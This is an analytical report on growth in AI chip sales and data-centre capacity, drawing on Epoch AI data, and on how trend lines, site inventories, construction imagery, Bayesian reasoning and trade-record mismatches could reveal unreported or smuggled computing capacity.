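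| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold since 2022 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The two columns grow at different rates. Over any year,

growth of the stock = 1 + sales during the year ÷ stock at the start

From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, buyers added 11.6 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 5.0 million, so the stock grew 3.3x, while quarterly sales grew 2.9x. If sales grew by the same factor every year, the stock would eventually grow by that factor too. But after a surge like the one in 2023, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while because the old stock is small compared with what buyers are adding.

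The starting date also affects the measured growth of the stock, because a total that begins at zero in 2022 grows very quickly at first, regardless of market conditions. Epoch AI has published a longer series for Nvidia alone, in which cumulative computing power grew 2.3x a year from 2019.

### The January and October results

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x and a doubling time of seven months. According to its explanation of the method, Epoch fitted the trend to the quantities sold each quarter, so 3.3x is the growth rate of additions to capacity, although the quoted phrase describes the total stock. The stock also grew 3.3x in the year to September 2025, and the record for the largest site has grown at that rate since August 2024, but these matches are a coincidence.

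The October 2026 analysis measures additions. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly 6x in 2023.

The January table shows both results. Quarterly sales rose 5.9x between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market. A trend line through the seven quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025 rises 2.7x a year. The January analysis fitted a single trend line to a slow year, a surge and a period of steadier growth, so its average rate doesn't describe any of the three well. The October figure is better for forecasting.

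The January fit also probably treated missing data as a fall in sales. A line through the 14 quarters with complete Nvidia data rises 3.9x a year. The table has a fifteenth quarter, the last of 2025, for which Epoch AI had Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October and Google's up to 2 November. Including it lowers the rate to 3.4x, close to the published figure.

A second problem is that sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, which makes growth look faster rather than slower. Epoch AI says that the effect is minimal because these companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but its own table gives them 25% of the computing capacity sold in the first quarter. Part of that 25% is an artefact, because the table spreads Amazon's 2024 sales of Trainium2 evenly over the year although the chip became available only towards the end. For Nvidia and Google alone,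 growth over the 14 quarters is 3.6x a year.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but says it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July.

The lull is a plausible explanation, because new chips have provided nearly half of recent growth. At the prices in the January table, buyers spent about $29 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and $51 billion a year later, 1.8x as much. Each dollar also bought 1.6x as much computing capacity. An H100 cost about $25,000, while Blackwell's first main chip, the B200, cost about $14,600 per H100-equivalent. That gain ended once Blackwell had replaced Hopper. The B300, which followed, costs about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so it provides less 8-bit computing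 capacity per dollar than the B200.

The lack of statistical significance does not show that growth is steady. Quarterly growth ranged from 12% to 43% during the first nine months of 2025, and with that much variation only a large slowdown would stand out in two or three years of data. More recent evidence suggests faster growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. If world sales had grown 2.5x in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the extra million would add over 10% to them.

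### Located and unlocated capacity

For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI compared 5.2 million H100-equivalents operating at the sites in its database with a world total of 20.2 million. Coverage was therefore 26%, and the remainder was

20.2 million − 5.2 million = 15.0 million H100-equivalents

That is about 22 times the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest known site at the time.

Five companies own most of the remainder. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million, according to Epoch AI. Their sites in the June table held only about 3.6 million, so they owned roughly 10.7 million of the 15.0 million that nobody had located. They report the spending in their accounts but rarely say which building the chips went to.

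Delivery times explain another part, because chips sold in one quarter may not be running until the next, or later. The total of 20.2 million is close to what the January table implies companies had sold by the end of 2025, so Epoch AI seems to have already allowed one quarter for installation. If buyers needed two quarters, another 3.7 million H100-equivalents would not yet have been in use.

About 1.6 million of the chips were sold before 2024. Some have probably been retired, and many of the others will be in older buildings, which Epoch AI mostly excludes because it focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later. Even if all of them had been scrapped, that would explain only a tenth of the remainder.

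Data centres below 100 MW, which Epoch AI's search can miss, could hold much more. A site with 50 MW of IT power would hold about 36,000 H100-equivalents if it had as many per megawatt as Colossus 1 had in 2024, so a hundred such sites would hold 3.6 million. None would come near the record for the largest site.

The search has also concentrated on the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself. That share of the March total is about 2 million H100-equivalents. The June table has one Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100-equivalents.

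Epoch AI's later additions suggest that a lot of capacity had been missing from its database simply because nobody had looked for it. By September 2026, the database had 86 sites and an estimated coverage of 44%. Assuming sales 2.5x those of a year earlier and one quarter for installation, the world total was about 33 million H100-equivalents, so 44% coverage implies 14.6 million. The sites already known in June would have held about 9.8 million by the middle of September, or 30% of the total, if construction had kept to the June schedule. The researchers therefore seem to have found nearly 5 million H100-equivalents in three months, which is more than four times the capacity of Colossus 2 and about as much as they had located in all the time before April. Revised estimates for known sites may account for part of this.

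On the same assumptions, unlocated capacity still rose from 15.0 million to almost 19 million. Coverage can improve while unlocated capacity grows because the total is growing so quickly. Neither number shows whether an owner is hiding a site.

### When a change in the remainder would be suspicious

The remainder for the whole world is far too uncertain to reveal a single hidden site. Epoch AI's November coverage estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. On a total of 33 million H100-equivalents, that interval is 16 million wide, about 14 times what Colossus 2 had in June.

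Changes over time are easier to interpret than the level, because an error that stays the same from one quarter to the next cancels out. Changes in installation time can still distort them. If sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 2.5x those of a year earlier, they came to 9.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 106,000 a day. At that rate, Colossus 2's June capacity equals less than eleven days of world sales. If buyers took eleven days longer to install their chips, the remainder would grow as much as if a data centre of that size had gone unreported.

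A comparison for one owner would be more sensitive. Suppose a company buys 1 million H100-equivalents a quarter, its purchases over a year are uncertain by 15%, and installation might take a quarter longer than expected. The first error is 0.6 million and the second is 1 million. If they are independent, the combined error is

√(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

Even when the analyst looks at only one company, a hidden site would have to be larger than Colossus 2 was in June to stand out. The calculation works better for a smaller buyer, because both errors are smaller when a company buys fewer chips. It works less well for a company like Huawei, whose 2025 sales You and colleagues put at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The difference between those two figures, 170,000, is twice the estimated capacity of the Horinger campus.

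How long a gap lasts can help to distinguish between the explanations. Chips waiting for a building or a power connection should appear at some site within a few quarters. A lasting fall in one owner's coverage after a stable year would be more suspicious, provided researchers were searching its sites as thoroughly as before. They would still have to rule out resale, rented space in other companies' buildings and a move to smaller sites.

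An analyst might also find more chips at a company's sites than the company is thought to have bought. An incomplete search can't explain that, so either the sales estimate is too low or the company has another supplier. Smuggled chips could cause such an excess for a particular country but not for the world, because the manufacturer's accounts already include the original sale.

### Power, memory and money

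Growth of 2.5x a year cannot continue indefinitely. The limit that stops it matters for both the trend and the remainder, because some limits take effect before a company sells its chips and others afterwards.

The first limit on chip sales is manufacturing capacity, and a shortage of it would slow sales without leaving any chips unaccounted for. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the processor). Newer processors also need more memory. The H100 has 80 GB, its successor the H200 has 141 GB, and the B300 has about 100 GB more than the B200. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand its capacity, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute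 crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

Companies can buy chips before they have the power to run them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026), Epoch AI calculated that all the chips it tracked would draw over 10 GW. Those sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone would draw 2.1 GW, twice as much as those sold a year earlier. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double the requirement, to more than 4 GW for that quarter's sales. If the requirement doubled again by the third quarter of 2026, that quarter's chips would need about 8.5 GW. The 96 sites in the late-November version of Epoch AI's database have 19.6 GW in total. If power companies and turbine makers cannot keep up, chips will accumulate in warehouses, and the remainder will rise even if no company is hiding capacity.

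Opinions differ most about financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and perhaps more than they can raise themselves. It uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The trade publication Forkast reports that Anthropic obtained $71 billion of private credit in two months, which gives this conclusion some support.

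An article in The Information about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda takes the opposite view, describing capital as the primary bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion by Huang's estimate, and the consultancy McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, which implies a total investment approaching $7 trillion. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 156 GW would cost $4.7 trillion.

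The two sides may be describing different borrowers. A leading developer with fast-growing revenue and large partners can raise money on better terms than a smaller cloud company can. The two sides may also be describing different periods, since Epoch AI's claim concerns only the immediate future. Even the richest buyers are approaching the limit of what they can fund from their operations. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, after which they would have to borrow more, sell shares or use up savings.

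Money might become the tighter constraint if computing capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year. If a dollar buys 1.35x more computing each year, as Epoch AI assumes in its work on training runs, that growth requires spending to rise 1.85x a year. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about $60 billion of AI chips. Two more years at 1.85x would bring that to $205 billion a quarter, or over $800 billion a year, before the cost of servers, networks and buildings. Lenders and shareholders may provide that much, but Anthropic's success in raising a small fraction of it is only weak evidence that they will. A more efficient generation of chips would postpone the problem.

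Slower growth in total chip sales would eventually affect the largest developers too. So far they have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. It adds that accelerating total production would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

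A single site is much further from that ceiling. The largest known data centre held about 3% of the world's installed AI computing capacity in September 2024 and about 4% in June 2026. If the record for a single site kept growing 3.3x a year and the world total 2.5x, the largest site's share would not reach 10% until late 2029. Total chip supply therefore does not rule out a site well above the trend line in 2026 or 2027, though its owner would have more difficulty getting enough power than enough chips.

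## What a data centre above the trend line would show

A site well above the trend line might belong to an unusually fast builder, or its capacity estimate might be wrong, and neither would involve unreported capacity. There appears to be no published rule for how far above the line a site must be before it counts as evidence of concealment. The thresholds below are therefore original calculations, based mainly on Epoch AI's published data and several assumptions that could reasonably be changed.

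### Multiples of trend and lead time

A site's multiple of trend is its capacity divided by the trend baseline for the same date. The line Epoch AI fitted in June gives a baseline of about 1.45 million H100-equivalents for 4 December 2026. The upper limit of the 90% prediction interval is about 1.9 million, or 1.3 times trend. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1,475,000 in late November, is almost exactly on the line. New Carlisle is at 0.56 times trend, and Huawei's campus at Horinger is at 0.06.

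A multiple can also be expressed as a lead in time. The line doubles every seven months, so a site at twice trend has the capacity that the line will reach seven months later:

lead time in months = 7 × log2(multiple of trend)

A data centre with three times the compute on the trend line would be 11 months ahead of trend, and one with ten times the compute would be 23 months ahead. A site with 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2026 would match the trend line's value for the record in early July 2027.

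Lead times are easier to judge than multiples of the trend because they can be compared with construction schedules. At 1.3 times trend, the lead is under three months, which is about the usual error in dating a record holder. At ten times trend, the lead is 23 months, about as long as it takes to build one of the largest sites, which according to Epoch AI go from empty land to operation in under two years. The owner would have had to finish such a site before the builders of comparable sites had broken ground.

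A data centre at twice the trend line could be five to ten months ahead of it, depending on the growth rate, which ranges from 2.3x to 5.1x a year in Epoch AI's simulations.

### How far ordinary error can lift a site above the line

The prediction interval assumes steady growth and doesn't allow for the larger errors that are likely when researchers have only just started studying a site. It is therefore too narrow for judging a newly discovered one.

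Suppose that growth is really 5.1x a year, the top of the simulated range, and that this steeper line crosses the fitted one in early August 2025, the average date of the data. By 4 December 2026 the two lines have had 1.32 years to separate:

(5.1 ÷ 3.27)^1.32 = 1.8

At the faster rate, the baseline would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The site estimate also adds error. For a little-studied site, the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true value about 80% of the time.

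Multiplying 1.8 by 1.5 gives 2.7, but this overstates the 90% limit, because both errors would have to be near their own limits at once. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of squares. The values are 0.357 for growth, 0.316 for the site estimate and 0.122 for the usual scatter of records around the line:

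√(0.357² + 0.316² + 0.122²) = 0.49

The upper limit of the wider 90% interval is then e^(1.645 × 0.49), or 2.2 times the trend value, which is about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. A data centre at twice the trend value would fall inside this interval, but one at three times the trend value would not.

The table applies the same assumptions to five multiples. The last column gives the chance that ordinary growth and error would make the record appear at least this high, if the record holder were a little-studied site. The power column uses Colossus 2's ratio of 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

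| Multiple of trend | H100-equivalents on 4 December 2026 | Lead time | IT power | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.9 million | 3 months | 1.6 GW | 30% |
| 2x | 2.9 million | 7 months | 2.5 GW | 8% |
| 3x | 4.4 million | 11 months | 3.7 GW | 1% |
| 5x | 7.3 million | 16 months | 6.1 GW | 0.05% |
| 10x | 14.5 million | 23 months | 12.3 GW | Below 0.001% |

These chances assume that the analyst knows when the site opened. Less-studied sites have a dating error of six months, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in capacity. Including this error raises the chance of a reading above twice the trend from 8% to 15%, and the chance of one above three times the trend from 1% to 5%.

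The smallest probabilities in the table are too low to believe. They assume that errors follow a bell curve, which describes ordinary estimation error but leaves out gross mistakes, and those happen much more often than one time in two thousand.

Epoch AI's mistake about the cooling equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin shows how large such errors can be. If the researchers had kept the resulting figure of 1.5 GW and assumed chips like those at Fairwater Atlanta, they would have estimated that the site had 1.5 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents when it opened in April 2026, 2.2 to 2.7 times the baseline for that month. They published a figure of 450,000, well below the trend line.

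### Ordinary explanations for each multiple

An analyst who finds a site above the trend line should first look for an ordinary explanation large enough to account for the gap. Many known sources of error change an estimate by a factor of about 1.5 or 2, so a single one can explain a site at twice the trend but not one at five times the trend.

| Multiple of trend | Ordinary explanations still open | What to check first |
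|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Normal scatter; a building that opened a quarter early | The opening date |
| 2x | Faster growth; two campuses counted as one; a confusion over GB200 units or number formats | What the site and chip counts include |
| 3x | Misidentified cooling equipment; a factor-of-two mistake on top of normal error; a very fast builder | A separate power estimate, such as one from the substation |
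| 5x | Planned capacity compared with today's baseline; several mistakes in the same direction | Whether the buildings are finished |
| 10x | A misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units | The arithmetic |

Counting announced plans can easily put a data centre at five times the trend. *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, from Kiplinger, describes Stratos, a proposed data centre in Utah that would use 9 GW if fully built. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power and the chips match those at Colossus 2, the finished site would have 7.6 million H100-equivalents, or 5.2 times the baseline for December 2026. But litigation has delayed the start of the project, and its backers say the first phase would use only 1.5 GW.

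A data centre at ten times the trend is close to physically impossible in 2026. It would need 12.3 GW of IT power, while all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW combined. If the installed total is now about 40 million H100-equivalents, as the earlier assumptions about sales and installation time imply, the site would also hold over a third of the world's AI computing capacity. A reported figure that high would far more likely be an error, like the one that made Summit look ten times faster than it was.

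### Breaks in trend without concealment

A company can openly announce and build a site far above the trend line. SpaceXAI might do this at Colossus 2. In late September, Elon Musk said the site was running 550,000 Nvidia chips and gave dates for three more batches of 220,000 each, the last by the end of December, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report.

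The report leaves the year-end total unclear. The three batches add up to 660,000 chips, which is also the number Musk reportedly planned to have online by then. If they are in addition to the 550,000, the total would be 1.21 million chips. That is about 3.0 million H100-equivalents, or 1.9 times the trend baseline for 31 December. If 660,000 is the total, the site would have about 1.65 million H100-equivalents and be roughly on trend.

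The available power makes the higher reading doubtful. At Colossus 2's current efficiency, 3.0 million H100-equivalents would need about 2.6 GW for the computers alone. Analysts expect the site's generating capacity to rise from 0.4 GW in January to about 2.4 GW by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. The November estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 590,000 chips, also fits the lower reading better.

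Musk has also said he is "highly confident" that SpaceX, the company behind SpaceXAI, could build 10 GW of data centres in 2027. If it were all on one site, with the same power ratio and chips as before, it would provide 8.4 million H100-equivalents, 1.6 times the trend baseline for January 2028. With chips as efficient as those implied by Meta's plans for Hyperion, it would provide three times the baseline. But the analysts cited by Tom's Hardware are tracking several sites, and splitting the capacity between them would bring each one closer to the line or below it. They also warn that finished buildings may not contain working chips.

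If SpaceX met this target, it would show that a company can build faster than the trend line predicts, but it would provide no evidence about hidden capacity. Analysts would then need to fit a steeper line.

### Hidden sites below the line

But a hidden site is likely to be far below the trend line. A company could hide a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times what the largest site had in September 2024, and that site would be at only 0.2 times trend in December 2026. The company could also spread 2 million H100-equivalents over 20 sites of 100,000, each at 0.07 times trend.

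*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, describes this possibility as a problem for power-based detection. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW, enough to host parts of a distributed cluster. The problem gets worse as chips improve, because the same computing capacity needs less power each year.

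*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough upper bound on the largest cluster that anyone could be hiding. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

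If every untraced chip were in one building, that site would be at 0.7 times the trend value for December 2026. If the untraced share has stayed the same while the world total has roughly doubled, the largest possible hidden site is now about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 times the trend value. Such a site would still be inside the wider 90% interval, so a test that looks only for sites far above the trend line would miss it.

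### Published thresholds are absolute sizes

The closest published equivalents to a threshold for suspicion are in proposals for international agreements on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these proposals. Four set limits, all of them absolute amounts of computing with no reference to a trend.

For example, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes prohibiting systems above 10^20 FLOP/s, and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* proposes prohibiting those above 10^19. If both limits refer to 8-bit operations, they equal about 50,000 and 5,000 H100s. The higher limit is 3.5% of the trend-line value for December 2026. Scher and colleagues propose mandatory monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

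An absolute limit suits an agreement of this kind because the danger from a hidden site depends on what its owner can do with it, not on the size of other companies' sites. A limit set at a fixed multiple of the trend would also become more permissive over time. Twice the trend is 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2026 but over 10 million in January 2028. The concern in the proposals is that the limit may need to become stricter, since better training methods could reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

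Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that investigators can usually find a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) or more if the owner is not trying to hide it. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. That range is 0.007 to 0.07 times the trend line's value for December 2026.

These figures are tentative. The limit of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that there has been little research on concealment.

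### A site missing from the inventory

The site inventory is often a better baseline than the trend line. Suppose researchers find an unlisted site with 2 million H100-equivalents operating on 1 February 2027. The trend value for that day is about 1.75 million, so the site is 1.14 times the trend. That is well inside even the narrow prediction interval, so an analyst with only the trend line would see nothing unusual.

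Compared with the inventory, the same site would be a major discovery because it would probably be the largest in the world. Epoch AI projected in August that Colossus 2 would have 1.82 million H100-equivalents by that month, and the other sites in its schedule are much smaller. Errors in the two sites' estimates leave about a 40% chance that Colossus 2 is larger.

The inventory removes some of the earlier uncertainty about growth. The wider interval allowed for growth of 5.1x a year, which would have put the record at about 2.6 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. The largest known site has a little over half of that, so known sites have not grown that fast. If the analyst removes the allowance for uncertain growth, the chance of a reading above twice the trend falls from 8% to 2%. A site that large should therefore surprise an analyst who trusts the inventory more than one who has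 only the June trend line.

Many AI data centres are missing from Epoch AI's database, which covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. It would therefore be ordinary for a site of 50,000 H100-equivalents to be unlisted. An unlisted site of 2 million would be strange, even though it is close to the trend line, because researchers have searched hardest for the largest sites.

The inventory can also provide a baseline for a single country. The largest known Chinese sites have about 130,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese site with 500,000 would be at only 0.34 times the world trend but almost four times as large as any other known site in the country. Too few Chinese sites have known dates to fit a reliable trend line, but this comparison does not need one. Researchers have searched less thoroughly in China than in the United States, so a large discovery there would be less surprising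 than the ratio suggests.

Neither baseline works well far into the future. The June trend line is almost certainly too high by 2030, and Kiplinger's list, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, is missing projects that nobody has announced. The five largest sites listed for 2030 have between 3.7 and 5.1 million H100-equivalents, while the trend line reaches about 55 million at the start of that year. An unlisted site twice as large as any on the list would be at 0.2 times the trend.

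### How long construction would be visible

A very large site takes so long to build that satellites would photograph it many times before it opened. The construction times below start from the first date on which Epoch AI's June table lists each site as still empty. They are minimums because construction sometimes began earlier, and most of the times for later stages are projections based on plans.

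| Site | First empty entry | Time to first capacity | Time to largest listed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | June 2025 | 4 months | 12 months (760,000) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months (1.1 million) |
| Goodnight | May 2025 | 13 months | 28 months (2.0 million) |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | 18 months | 31 months (2.0 million) |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | January 2025 | 22 months | 34 months (3.5 million) |
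| Hyperion | December 2024 | 36 months | 36 months (3.7 million) |

For Prometheus, the largest stage counted is the largest it had reached by June, because later stages have been delayed. Colossus 2 is the best guide to how quickly a company can build a very large site. If it reaches the projected 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, it will have done so 24 months after its first entry, which listed no capacity.

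An unlisted site with 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 would therefore probably have been under construction by early 2025. With chips like those at Colossus 2, it would need about 1.7 GW of IT power. That is eight to ten times as much as the Google building in Omaha, whose seven cooling towers are clearly visible from above.

The site's buildings should have had roofs by early September 2026. Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time to install the racks and network. It uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

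Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI. That is about 240 images over two years, or 120 if clouds spoil half of them. A site could remain unlisted that long only if nobody had looked in the right place or recognised what they saw. Finding such a site therefore depends much more on how many places researchers check than on how many images are available.

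The owner could make the site harder to recognise. Using an existing warehouse would avoid land clearing and roof construction, and a design without visible fans would remove the clearest sign of AI chips. Splitting the project between distant buildings would make each part look ordinary. But a warehouse with 1.7 GW of computers would still need an enormous power supply and somewhere to release the heat.

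Build times also help test a claim that a site has suddenly appeared. If images from a year ago show an empty field, an estimate of 2 million H100-equivalents is more likely to be wrong than the site is to have been built twice as fast as Colossus 2. If the images show a construction site of the right size, the researchers missed it. Neither result would show whether the owner had broken a reporting rule.

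### From a signal to a probability

Even a signal that is rare at ordinary sites does not make concealment likely, because concealed sites may be rarer still. Bayes' rule combines both facts. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of concealment before the signal appears, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if capacity is hidden ÷ chance of the signal if it is not

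posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1% of large data centres are hidden from authorities that require their owners to report them, and that a certain signal is ten times likelier at a hidden site than at any other. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 10 = 10 ÷ 99

The probability that a site with the signal is hidden is 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. For example, if 10 of 1,000 large data centres are hidden, and the signal appears at half of the hidden sites and 5% of the others, it would flag 5 hidden sites and about 50 ordinary ones, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A total of 1,000 is realistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

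Nobody has measured the prior or the likelihood ratio for real data centres, and the answer changes a lot with both:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |

If the prior probability of concealment is 1%, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 100 to make concealment as likely as not. Two independent signals with ratios of 10 each would be enough, because the ratios multiply. They would not be enough if both came from the same source, such as an estimate of a site's power and a chip count that researchers calculated from it.

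An estimate far above the trend line may be evidence against concealment. Suppose a hidden site has 500,000 H100-equivalents. An outside estimate would have to be almost nine times too high to put it at three times trend. For an announced project on the scale of SpaceX's plans, a much smaller error, or none, would produce the same reading. If readings above three times trend occur at 1% of ordinary record holders but only 0.1% of hidden sites, such a reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would reduce a 1% probability of concealment to about 0.1%.

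The ratio could be above one in special cases. If a country limited sites to 50,000 H100-equivalents, any working site with 2 million would break the rule unless it had an exemption, and investigators could show that without a trend line. Evidence that an owner had avoided a required filing would be more useful than evidence that the site was large.

A 9% probability can justify buying a high-resolution image or asking the owner for an explanation, because either step is minor compared with missing a real violation. It would not justify accusing the owner publicly, because the accusation would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

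### Repeated checks and false alarms

An analyst who checks often enough will eventually find a site above almost any threshold. Even if the model is correct, one new record in twenty should be above the 90% prediction interval, and Epoch AI's series had nine records in under 22 months. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of nine new records would be too high is

1 − 0.95^9 = 37%

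Monthly checks of the same site share most of their error. If the researchers have assumed the wrong chips, for example, the site could trigger an alarm every month for a year, and those twelve alarms would count as one piece of evidence. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twelve checks is between 5%, if the error never changes, and 46%, if the checks are independent.

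The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten checks to 5%, each check should have a 0.5% chance of one. With the combined standard deviation of 0.49 from earlier, this raises the threshold from 2.2 to about 3.6 times trend. The correction works even if the errors in different checks are related, but it does not protect against mistakes outside the error model, such as the one at Fairwater Wisconsin.

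With the higher threshold, an analyst could avoid nearly all false alarms but would have almost no chance of finding a hidden site. In December 2026, the threshold of 3.6 times the trend is 5.2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the bound on hidden capacity suggested by Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning.

Choosing the baseline after seeing the result is another form of repeated checking. Reasonable changes to Epoch AI's data moved the trend baseline for 6 November 2026 between 1.13 and 1.48 million H100-equivalents. A site with 1.9 million would be 1.7 times the lowest baseline but only 1.3 times the highest. An analyst who tried all the baselines and reported only the lowest could make an ordinary site look suspicious. To avoid this, analysts should choose the data, start date and threshold before they examine a new site, and publish every check, including those that raise no alarm.

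## Other evidence of unreported capacity: trade records, chip accounting and inspection

A hidden site may be far below the trend line, so investigators also try to trace chips. Exporting and importing countries both record shipments, and their records should agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI, which published this comparison in September 2026, considers it consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

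### What the gap in trade records supports

Economists call two countries' records of the same trade "mirror statistics". Wan Hasan, Ahmad Zuhkhori and colleagues, in *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia*, compared Malaysia's records for 2010 with those of its main trading partners, using the formula

gap = (partner's recorded imports − Malaysia's recorded exports) ÷ Malaysia's recorded exports

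The gap between Malaysia's recorded exports and its trading partner's recorded imports was less than 1% for Thailand but 101% for China. China recorded $50.4 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $25.1 billion of exports to China. These figures cover all goods and date from long before anyone had a reason to smuggle AI chips.

The server gap is much larger, at 533%. If China normally records twice as much as Malaysia, $0.6 billion of exports would appear as $1.2 billion of imports, leaving $2.6 billion to explain. But a total for all goods is a poor benchmark for one product, because errors in different products partly cancel out. Wan Hasan and colleagues also compared ten products that Malaysia exported to Viet Nam. They seem to have divided each difference by the average of the two countries' figures, so a result of 200% means one country recorded nothing. The server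 gap is 145% on that scale, and six of the ten products had larger gaps. The gap for computer parts was 167%, which means one country recorded about 11 times as much as the other.

The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its direction, with China recording more than Malaysia, fits smuggling, since an exporter evading American controls has to mislead officials along the route, while the buyer has less to hide. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). But the gap ran in the same direction in the ordinary trade of 2010.

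Trade through a third country is one innocent cause of mismatches between export and import records. Countries usually record exports by destination and imports by origin. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar effect in trade between China and the United States, where goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally raised American import figures above China's export figures.

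The same convention makes the gap harder to explain by smuggling. China should count a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, so it would not widen the Malaysian gap. Smuggling could explain the gap only if the servers were assembled in Malaysia, or if Chinese importers declared Malaysia as the origin of servers made elsewhere.

Misclassifying goods, accidentally or deliberately, can also produce a gap between two countries' trade records. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. According to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), the exporter had declared them as electric components. If the servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, China would have recorded an import of servers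 and Malaysia an export of components. Officers found the shipment in the airport's free trade zone, and some countries exclude goods that only pass through such zones from their trade statistics.

Two other common causes are too small to matter much. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but even a 10% addition would explain only $60 million. Goods that leave in one year and arrive in the next make little difference to a two-year total.

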